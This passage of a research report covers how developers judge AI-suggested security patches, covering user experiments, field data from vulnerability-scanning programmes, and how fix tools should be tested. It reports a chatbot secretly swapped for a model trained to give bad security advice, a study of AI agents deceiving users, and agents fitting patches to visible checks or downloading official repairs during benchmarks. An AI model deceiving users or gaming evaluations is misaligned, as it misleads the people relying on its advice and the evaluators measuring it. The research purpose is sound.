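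Four of the six ratings predicted the 372 choices. The table shows how much a one-point advantage on each rating raised a patch's odds of selection, with the other ratings held equal. The last column gives the resulting probability of selection for a patch that would otherwise have had a 50% chance.

| Rating | Odds of selection multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The patch preserves what the program already does | 2.6 | 73% |
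| I understand how it removes the flaw | 2.5 | 72% |
| It does remove the flaw | 2.1 | 67% |
| It needs no further changes | 1.9 | 65% |

Understanding a fix predicted its selection about as well as believing that it worked. Only two ratings did not predict selection, and they concerned whether the participant understood the fix's purpose and how it changed the program's behaviour. The ratings may not have caused the choices, because someone who already liked a fix may have scored it higher on everything. The professionals made only 56 choices, too few for any rating to be a significant predictor among them.

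In their written explanations, students mentioned security more often than professionals did (49% of answers against 27%). Professionals more often mentioned good coding practices, such as sensible variable names (14% against 3%). Both differences were statistically significant. Professionals also more often mentioned how easy the code was to understand (43% against 34%), but that difference could be due to chance.

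Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were secure because they had already passed the tests. That would be reasonable in this experiment but risky elsewhere, because many patches in PatchBench stopped the original exploit and then failed a stricter check.

Style also influenced the choices. At the end, 86% of participants said readability had affected their decisions, 82% said comments in the code had, and only 43% said the number of changed lines had. A language model can write clear comments for a wrong patch as easily as for a correct one. Some participants put security ahead of style, including one who chose the less readable patch because it checked file names properly.

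The experiment cannot show whether any of the participants would catch a bad patch, because the researchers had tested every patch and checked by hand that it removed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour. Participants chose between two acceptable patches and could not reject both, edit them, run the tests or look at the rest of the project. Iannone and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some participants start from a plausible but incorrect patch, to see whether they carry its errors into their own repair.

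### Labels that change the choice

After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told the participants that a person had written one of the two patches and a language model the other. Models had written both. The "human" patch was the one the participant had chosen in half of the cases and the one they had rejected in the other half. The participants could then change their choice.

| Group | Switched when their choice was labelled human | Switched when their choice was labelled AI |
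|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Participants' odds of switching to the other patch were three times as high when the label attributed their chosen patch to AI. Of the 44 switches, 32 were towards the supposedly human patch and 12 were away from it. Participants still kept their original choice in 83% of cases after learning that it was supposedly AI-written.

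The professionals switched equally often under both labels, but this is weak evidence that experience protects people from the effect. With only 28 choices under each label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the students'. A 2019 experiment, done before language models wrote such patches, also makes the role of experience harder to explain. According to Papotti and colleagues, it found that inexperienced developers trusted automatic repairs more than human ones.

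Participants had switched in 19% of the 101 cases where their explanation mentioned the label, compared with 9% of the 271 where it did not. Some admitted that they preferred human work, and one said they were "biased" towards the human expert because it was unclear what instructions the model had received. Some of the other switches may have come from a second look at the code. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without labels, so it does not show how much of the difference came from distrust of AI and how much from confidence in people.

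Papotti and colleagues found that a label can also attract reviewers. After the students made their choices, the researchers told one group, truthfully, that SeqTrans was a security tool, and told the other group, falsely, that a general repair tool was the security tool. In both groups, students switched towards the tool with the security label, whether or not its patches were correct.

Many of these switches didn't help or made the result worse. In the group given true information, 36 switches replaced one wrong patch with another, and 17 replaced a correct patch with a wrong one. The label was accurate, but SeqTrans had a correct patch for only one flaw. Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, a readiness to defer to apparent expertise. They could not tell whether the true and false labels had equally strong effects.

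An AI security scanner carries both labels. If its users react like the students in these experiments, the "AI" label would make them more doubtful and the "security tool" label would make them more trusting. Neither experiment combined the labels, so the net effect is unknown.

### Clearer reports and faster repairs

A developer who writes the repair also has to judge the scanner's advice first. In 2025, Mamede, Campos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, tested whether a better report helps. Their tool, SECGen, takes a CodeQL alert and has GPT-4o write a report with a fixed structure:

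- a header with the type of flaw, its location and its severity
- a summary of what is wrong, where, why it matters and how an attacker could use it
- the path that data takes through the program
- a suggested fix with an explanation
- the tools that produced the report

In one example, a C function creates a password in temporary memory and returns its address. That memory is no longer valid once the function ends, so the program may crash or read the wrong data. CodeQL's message is "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd". SECGen's report explains the danger and suggests code that reserves memory that stays valid after the function returns.

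The 25 participants all knew C and were mostly graduate students, and 14 had no security experience. Each repaired three programs of about 100 lines, one with a SECGen report, one with CodeQL's own output and one with a report from Amazon Q, an AI-assisted code analysis tool. The researchers varied which report went with which program and did not tell participants which tool had produced each report.

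According to Mamede and colleagues, developers with SECGen's reports needed only 67% of the time that they needed with CodeQL's. This figure covers only correct repairs and comes from a statistical model. For the first program and a person with no security experience, the model estimates 211 seconds with SECGen and 105 seconds more with CodeQL:

211 ÷ (211 + 105) = 67%

The 67% saving is very uncertain. The estimate of 211 seconds has a standard error of 275 seconds, and the same model predicts a repair time below zero for the second program. The result supports a claim that SECGen's reports saved time in this experiment, but not that they would save 67% in general.

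Developers with SECGen's reports also wrote a higher share of correct fixes than those with CodeQL's, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The published table indicates that CodeQL's reports led to more incorrect patches, but the text instead says they led to more patches that removed the flaw while changing the program's behaviour or how other code calls it.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of a report's structure from that of its content. CodeQL's reports contained no suggested fix, while SECGen's fixes were correct for two of the programs and removed the flaw in the third. Participants may have been faster simply because they had usable code to copy. Many praised the clear sections in their comments, and all the novices found the suggested patches helpful. A fairer test of structure would give two groups the same fix, with one group reading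 it in SECGen's format and the other in plain text.

Amazon Q's reports identified the real flaw in only one of the three programs, the second, and contained no correct fix for any of them. Nobody who used these reports wrote a correct patch, even for the second program, where only the fix advice was wrong. Some people did write correct patches with CodeQL's output, which offered no fixes. Only about eight people used the Amazon Q report on the second program, and the experiment had no group working without a report.

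Some participants noticed that Amazon Q had reported the wrong flaw. Four of them were novices who had already worked with the SECGen and CodeQL reports, which may have taught them what to look for.

### Deliberately bad security advice

Two other experiments used deception, though neither tested developers reviewing code. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. The chatbot gave good advice for each person's first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

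Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. The researchers compared the chatbot's advice with records of what participants did on the computer, which is better evidence than asking them whether they trusted it.

People were most suspicious of the bad advice on encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with what they already knew. They generally believed the chatbot when it told them to run several antivirus programs at once. Such programs can interfere with each other, but the chatbot's explanation that one might catch what another missed sounded reasonable. The advice to delete apostrophes from usernames, in the earlier SQL example, might also persuade people because it sounds reasonable.

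The three rounds of good advice may have made the later mistakes harder to notice. A developer might come to trust a scanner in the same way, but the participants also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. With only 15 participants, the share of people who would follow all the bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than three-quarters.

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people used AI agents that deceived them, and only 2.7% identified the deception. Experts in the relevant subject were more susceptible than other participants. The study tested general users rather than security reviewers, but it suggests that expertise alone may not protect a reviewer.

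### Explanations and other safeguards

Iannone and colleagues recommend that repair tools explain how a patch prevents the attack, because reviewers prefer patches they understand. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, without improving how well people and AI performed together. Sources did more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers. For a scanner, a source might be a link to the library's documentation or the published advisory.

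Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily the reader can check it. In the research Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check the one-line SQL repair against the help page in a minute. To see that the mruby patch was wrong, the reviewer would need to understand how the compiler and the virtual machine pass arguments, which is most of the work of writing the correct fix.

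Another approach is to have reviewers write down where the flaw is and how to repair it before they see the tool's patch, then compare the two. Liu and Gao cite evidence that such exercises, known as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance. But people tend to give lower ratings to measures that make them deliberate, as *Is That Clear?* notes. A company that designs its scanner around user satisfaction might therefore remove a step that was preventing mistakes.

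## What happens to suggested fixes in real projects

Participants in the experiments had to judge every patch they saw, and the researchers usually knew which patches were correct. In a real project, developers can also ignore a patch, postpone it or rewrite it, and often nobody finds out whether it was correct. So records from real projects are better evidence of what developers do with fix advice than of how good the advice is.

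### What a merge or a rejection proves

A merged fix may be wrong, as the first Linux patch for Copy Fail was, or may have little to do with security. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a smart card library, that replaced `strcat`, a C function that joins pieces of text. One stated reason was that static analysers flag the function. Eli Schwartz, who raised the case on a security mailing list, took this as an attempt to reduce automated reports rather than to make OpenSC safer. Counting every merged security fix as a success would include changes like this one.

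Developers may also merge code without checking it. SRLabs, which sells code audits, cites a Sonar survey in which only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it.

A rejected fix may still be correct. The maintainers may already have another fix in progress, or they may consider the problem too minor to justify a change. Automated tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, and an agent's session can end before the work is finished. Pull requests are often closed without a recorded reason.

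Success rates also depend on whether a fix counts as finished when developers merge it or only when they release it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities found by Claude Opus 4.6. Joe Malcolm looked up the three the company had presented as examples. None appeared to have a CVE, and the fixes for two did not appear in any release.

### Copilot Autofix in 2024

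The best-known field figures for AI-written fixes come from the public beta of Copilot Autofix. GitHub's *Found means fixed* gives median times from May to July 2024 for new CodeQL alerts on customers' pull requests:

| Type of alert | Fix committed with Copilot Autofix | Resolved by hand |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cross-site scripting | 22 minutes | Almost 3 hours |
| SQL injection | 18 minutes | 3.7 hours |

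These figures are mainly of historical interest because Copilot Autofix ran on GPT-4o at the time, and GitHub has since changed the model more than once. They also overstate the benefit if developers mostly accepted suggestions for easy alerts.

Suppose there are 100 alerts. Half are simple and take 20 minutes each to resolve, half are difficult and take three hours each, and the tool saves no time on either kind. Developers accept its suggestions for 40 of the simple alerts and 10 of the difficult ones, then resolve the rest by hand. The median time is 20 minutes for alerts resolved with the tool and three hours for those resolved by hand, so the tool appears to make the work nine times faster even though it has no effect.

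GitHub says the manual times are for "the same alerts", but a developer resolves each alert only once, so this presumably means alerts of the same types. Comparing SQL injection alerts only with one another removes part of the bias, but one may need a single new line while another, like the sort-order case, needs a redesigned query. Randomly withholding suggestions for some alerts would have made the comparison fairer.

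The announcement also doesn't report how many suggestions developers saw, accepted or rejected, or how many of the committed fixes were correct. A developer who commits a suggestion without reading it will have a short fix time whether or not the fix is correct.

### Security pull requests from coding agents

Several research teams have studied AI agents' pull requests using AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests from GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev's creators identified the agents' work from account names, labels and other metadata. AIDev also includes review comments and decisions for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of this subset and Claude Code just over 1%, so an average across the subset mostly describes Codex.

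In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 submitted by AI agents. Some introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws, path traversal and inefficient text patterns, which an attacker may be able to exploit to slow a program down. Earlier studies of people's pull requests had linked the quality of the commit message, the note that describes a change, to how reviewers responded. For the agents' pull requests, message quality had little effect on acceptance or on how long a decision took. Rabbi and Turzo had to add new categories to existing lists of rejection reasons because some reasons applied only to AI-written security changes.

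Security work makes up a small part of what agents do. *Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests* (Wang, Do and Jermier, 2025), a study by three University of Waterloo students, used a language model to classify merged pull requests from the full collection. The model labelled 1.18% of the agents' pull requests as security-related, compared with 3.26% of those written by people. The agents' descriptions of their security changes were also much shorter, averaging 182 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 1,217 for people.

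The students' filter shows how misleading a merge rate can be. It was meant to remove pull requests that were unmerged or had other problems, such as missing code, and it kept 91% of the agents' pull requests and 78% of the people's. If it worked as described, at least 91% of the agents' pull requests had been merged. But the students also cite a finding by AIDev's creators that projects accept agents' pull requests significantly less often than people's. The results may differ because the full collection includes small projects, where the person who asked an agent for a change can also approve it. Those merges would be weak evidence of how an independent reviewer would judge the code.

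Reviewers may not notice when a pull request affects security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which had no comments discussing them. Whether a pull request raised or lowered the total number of vulnerabilities did not affect whether developers accepted it. However, 98.5% left that total unchanged, so few could have shown an effect.

### How curl's view of AI reports changed

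In January 2026, the widely used data transfer program curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted fewer poor reports and less work checking them. According to SRLabs, curl also tried receiving reports through GitHub, then returned in February to HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. The project needed to handle reports privately, track their quality, ban abusive reporters and publish invalid reports clearly marked as invalid.

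Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, but some were now receiving hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Many of the people submitting them knew too little about the flaws to answer the maintainers' questions.

The reports have since become much better. By late October, curl was willing to sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers. On 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in one email, many with suggested patches, plus 23 reports of ordinary bugs. Within two weeks, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's maintainers had given an initial verdict on all 45 vulnerability reports:

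| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if any real bug counts. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Part of the difference is because curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

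The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the report described, so a maintainer who followed the advice would have introduced the flaw.

Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg doesn't say how many patches fell into each group. He notes that users had never run into these bugs, many of which were theoretical, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

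### Anthropic's scanner and the patches from Project Glasswing

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic normally has security researchers check the findings before maintainers receive them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track that skips this review, intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

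Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects in an early test. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Curl's results look much worse, but the scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings there as low severity and the other as medium. The testers also applied Anthropic's criteria, whereas curl's maintainers applied their own. Neither result measures the quality of the suggested patches.

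Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities that Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
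| Patched | 629 |

The rows do not follow the same findings through successive steps. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' independent check, so those reports may include false positives. The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Claude's severity ratings were less accurate. An earlier count, which Anthropic published in May, covered 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The outside firms assessed all but a small number, which Anthropic handled. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. A maintainer who worked through the reports in order of Claude's ratings would have spent some time on less serious problems.

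In May, 6% of the reported vulnerabilities had a patch (97 patches for 1,596 vulnerabilities), according to the dashboard figures Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share was about 12%. The backlog still grew, because the number of reports rose by about 3,500 in just over five months and the number of patches rose by 532. The totals are uncertain because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November count.

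Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding as patched if a patch arrived after Anthropic sent the report, so the 629 patches are not a count of successful AI fixes. A maintainer may have written a patch without using any suggestion from Claude, and no one has to confirm that it removed the cause of the flaw. A low share of patched findings is equally weak evidence of bad advice, since maintainers may have received the newest reports only days before the count.

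### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft described Codename MDASH, a pilot that put much more human work into each report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which went privately to six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

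The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out how to repair them. They spent about two days on each project.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested repair.

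By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 were not yet available to people who wait for releases.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report had previously taken 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that pace, even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read. The 99 selected reports would take roughly 50 to 100 hours, perhaps less because the researchers had already checked them.

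However, the published totals do not include the number of real flaws among the discarded findings, so nobody can calculate the filter's recall.

### Comparing the fix rates

Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases in the programme it runs with OpenAI. It counts 466 with a merged fix, 213 with a fix awaiting a decision and 1,357 as "reported + confirmed". These counts add up to 2,036, so the last group apparently includes only reports without a fix, not all the confirmed bugs. If so, a third of the reports led to a proposed fix, and projects have merged 69% of those fixes.

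| Programme | Reports | Fixed or addressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits and OpenAI | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| MDASH | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| OSS Scanner at curl | 45 | About 30 | 67% |

The figure for curl is approximate. Stenberg wrote that 11 of the reported bugs remained unaddressed, and the reports had identified 41 real problems in all.

MDASH's high share may not be due to its human checks, since curl addressed an even larger share of reports that no human had checked in advance. Fix rates seem to depend heavily on who receives the reports. Curl has an active team that asked for the scan, and MDASH worked with only six projects, all from a GitHub funding programme. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, some of which may have no one available to respond. The programmes also differ in how long maintainers had to respond, how severe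 the flaws were and what counted as a fix, so readers cannot use the table to rank the quality of their advice.

### Why verification has become the bottleneck

AI has made it much easier to find possible flaws, but confirming and repairing them still takes an expert's time. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews. At that rate, the reviewers would never catch up. Sending unreviewed findings directly to maintainers avoids the queue at Anthropic, but the maintainers then have to check them.

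The workload can be just as bad for a single project. ImageMagick gets two or three reports a week, which together take one to three hours to understand. At that rate, 200 reports arriving at once would take 100 to 200 hours, or up to five weeks of full-time work for one person. Volunteers do much of this work. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations for almost three weeks from September 17, after curl took a summer break. No emergency occurred during the pause, but the foundation had already published 34 CVEs that September, a monthly record, before it began.

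SRLabs recommends that every report include something a maintainer can test, such as a proof of concept, a failing test or an explanation of how untrusted data reaches the dangerous code. An engineer at OpenSSL, the encryption library, told Pogorelec that a working exploit lets an engineer verify a report immediately.

An exploit is much less help in checking a suggested patch, because many patches in the PatchBench tests stopped the original exploit without repairing the cause. A maintainer still has to study the code. A Netty maintainer quoted by 商傳媒 said that fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, and that fixes depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

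## How to test a tool that gives fix advice

Maintainers have little time to check fixes, so they need to know how often a tool's fixes are right before they rely on it. The measured success rate depends heavily on the oracle, the check used to judge each patch. The table lists seven oracles, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner rerun | The scanner's rule no longer matches | A flaw in a form the rule doesn't cover, as in the `ping` example |
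| Build | The code compiles | Anything the program does when it runs |
| One PoC | One attack fails | Other inputs and other routes to the flaw |
| Many PoCs | Several attacks fail | Attacks that nobody tried, and broken features |
| Regression tests | Features that already had tests still work | The flaw itself, and features without tests |
| The original developers' tests | The program does what its developers intended near the flaw | Gaps the developers overlooked |
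| Expert review | Someone who studied the code thinks the cause is gone | Mistakes in the expert's own understanding |

The order is only rough, because PoCs test whether the flaw is gone and regression tests check whether the program still works, and a good patch has to pass both.

A check also has to run properly. If a patched program fails to start, the exploit fails too, and a test system that doesn't check for this will count the flaw as fixed. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three outcomes: the exploit worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, which earns no credit. *The History Is the Detector* describes another safeguard: the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) must work before the patch, fail after it and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but this shows only that they stopped those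 PoCs.

### Why one exploit is not enough

The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "the folder above", the library would write that file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path, which blocked the reported attack.

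But the check compared characters rather than folder names. If the chosen folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` begins with the same characters and passes, although it leads to a different folder. The developers fixed this in 2025 by including the slash after `target` in the comparison.

P2Patch, a tool by Iranmanesh and colleagues, searches for such gaps during the repair. One agent writes a PoC, another patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. Some of these exploits may be minor variations, because the system rejected exact repeats but did not check that each exploit was truly different.

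The final patches were then tested against 324 attacks that the agents had never seen and that the official repairs blocked. P2Patch blocked 85% of these on average across the 101 flaws, compared with 78% for a single attempt without PoCs. But 22 of its 98 accepted patches failed to block at least one attack.

Hidden checks matter because a model can fit its patch to the checks it sees. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches for ordinary software issues passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of those failed a hidden evaluation. After the model revised its patches using feedback from the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden evaluation. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed both by only 8, and increased the number that passed only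 the generated tests by 14.

### What the original developers' tests reveal

When developers repair a flaw, they often add tests for how the surrounding code should behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) used such tests in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 past security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. A patch had to compile, withstand ten runs of each proof of concept (PoC), pass the project's existing tests and then pass the tests developers had added with the official repair.

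In one of three experiments, they compared three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source agent framework:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof-of-concept exploit for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. Almost all of the patches passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in telling them apart.

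Le, Shi and Xing conclude that models are improving faster at stopping PoCs than at meeting the developers' intentions. Their figures support this only if improvement is measured by the percentage drop in failures. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, PoC failures fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the developers' tests fell by 30%, from 63 to 44. But the pass rate rose more on the developers' tests, by 17 percentage points compared with 12.5 on the PoCs.

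### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

A patch that fails the developers' tests may still have removed the flaw. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of the values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or letters. To decide how to treat the endpoints, the faulty version added together two internal codes for their types:

`if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING) goto handle_numeric_inputs;`

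PHP treated the endpoints as numbers if the total was lower than for two pieces of text. But some mixed pairs reached the same total as two pieces of text, including the number and empty array in the PoC, `range(9.9, [])`. PHP treated that pair as text, tried to read text that wasn't there and crashed. The title of the original bug report gives `range(9.9, '0')` as another call that crashed.

PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch could keep the sum and, just before PHP reads the text, raise an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

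However, PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')`, convert the `'0'` to a number and count down from 9.9. The defensive patch makes this call raise an error instead. The developers' new test checks the list that the call returns, so their patch passes and the defensive one fails. The defensive patch closes the flaw but breaks a feature, so it counts as harmful advice.

### How instructions change the score

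The other two experiments varied the information given to the agent. In one, Sonnet 4.0 either received the commands for building and testing each project or had to work them out.

| Language | PoC stopped, without commands | PoC stopped, with commands |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (25 bugs) | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| Go (62 bugs) | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Rust (25 bugs) | 80.0% | 84.0% |

Go and Rust projects mostly use standard commands that an agent can guess, while C and C++ projects have many different build systems. The 20-point rise for C and C++ is therefore plausible. But it amounts to only five bugs, and each condition ran once. Chance alone would produce a change this large at least 6% of the time, according to a standard paired test.

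The remaining experiment tested whether showing the agent the PoC helped. For Go, where the PoCs were short, readable programs, the number of PoCs stopped rose from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. For C and C++, where most PoCs were data files that a model can't easily interpret, the success rate stayed at 92%. Those bug reports already included a trace of the crash, so the file may have added little.

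Two tools' scores are comparable only if both tools received the same information. A scanner that raises a static alert usually has no proof-of-concept exploit to pass on, so a test that supplies one may overstate how well the scanner's fixes will work in practice.

### When an agent can look up the answer

Past flaws make convenient test cases because their official repairs are known, but those repairs are usually public, so a tool with internet access can look them up. Le, Shi and Xing left web search on in one test of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The agent downloaded the official repair within its first four actions after reading the bug report, and its patch passed every check. Switching off the search tool isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can still download the repair.

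A project's version history can also reveal the answer. For bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, the bug report mentioned an earlier issue. The agent searched the history for that issue, found the old repair and copied it almost line for line. A human developer might reasonably do the same, but this success is little evidence of whether the agent could have repaired a new flaw. In another test, the agent could read the folder containing the answers, and its edits matched the official patch.

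These leaks are easy to overlook. Le, Shi and Xing surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and none of the five used with AI agents dealt with all nine problems they had identified. One of the five, SEC-bench, includes the full version history and allows internet connections by default. Codex stopped 97.3% of the PoCs on SEC-bench in the tests described earlier, though that score doesn't show that it looked up any repairs.

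### Correct patches that count as failures

Test systems can also reject good patches. In the Go web framework Fiber, Claude Code fixed the flaw correctly and updated a test to cover it. The official fix had changed the same test file, so when the test system tried to add the developers' version, the edits clashed and the system recorded a failure without running the new test. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le, Shi and Xing now prevent them by restoring the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

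Another error came from a safety check inside Claude Code. The check relied on a second model that the researchers had not connected, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. Fifteen commands would use up the usual 30-minute limit, and the agent would appear unable to solve the task.

Tests can be so narrow that they reject valid fixes. Wu and colleagues cite researchers who wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary software issues. Those researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the issues depended on details of the official patch, so a different but valid solution could have failed. A fair evaluation should therefore have a person check at least some of the failures as well as the passes.

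Expert review is also an imperfect way to judge patches. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). In another, researchers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the official ones and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. An evaluation that only allows "correct" or "incorrect" would hide most of that uncertainty.

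### How many merged fixes are correct

Even an accurate score for the patches doesn't show what will end up in the software, because that also depends on the alerts and the reviewers. Suppose a scanner suggests one fix for every alert. Let *p* be the precision of its alerts and *c* the chance that a fix for a real flaw is correct. The share of suggestions that are correct is then *pc*. The rest either fail to repair a real flaw properly or change code that had no flaw. If reviewers accept a share *a* of the good fixes and *b* of the bad ones:

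share of merged fixes that are correct = *pca* ÷ (*pca* + (1 − *pc*)*b*)

In a set of 100 suggestions with the illustrative values *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, 30 fixes are correct and 70 are bad. Reviewers merge 24 of the correct fixes and 28 of the bad ones. Only 46% of the 52 merged fixes are correct, even though reviewers accept correct fixes at twice the rate of bad ones.

| Change to the example | Share of merged fixes that are correct |
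|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Reviewers accept every good fix (*a* = 1) | 52% |
| More fixes for real flaws are correct (*c* = 0.75) | 62% |
| More alerts are real (*p* = 0.9) | 62% |
| Reviewers accept fewer bad fixes (*b* = 0.2) | 63% |

With the original values of *p* and *c*, reviewers would have to be 21 times as likely to accept a good fix as a bad one for 90% of the merged fixes to be correct. The students in the Amsterdam experiment were only about twice as likely to call a patch correct when it was correct as when it was wrong. Improving the alerts and fixes would probably help a company more than relying on reviewers to catch the mistakes.

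The formula counts a harmless but needless edit as a bad fix, which some teams may find too strict. It also leaves out flaws that the scanner never reports. If the scanner in the example finds half of the real flaws, correct merged fixes will cover 20% of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use flaws from private code, or flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't reproduce repairs from that data. Wu and colleagues point out that using new flaws doesn't make up for weak tests.

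The test should include harmless code that triggers false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing. Otherwise, a tool could edit everything it is given without lowering its score. The proportion of harmless code should resemble that of a real project, because precision depends on how common flaws are.

Testers should present each flaw with correct guidance, with no guidance and with wrong guidance. They should report the results for each condition separately, whereas Mierczuk and colleagues averaged them in their headline figure.

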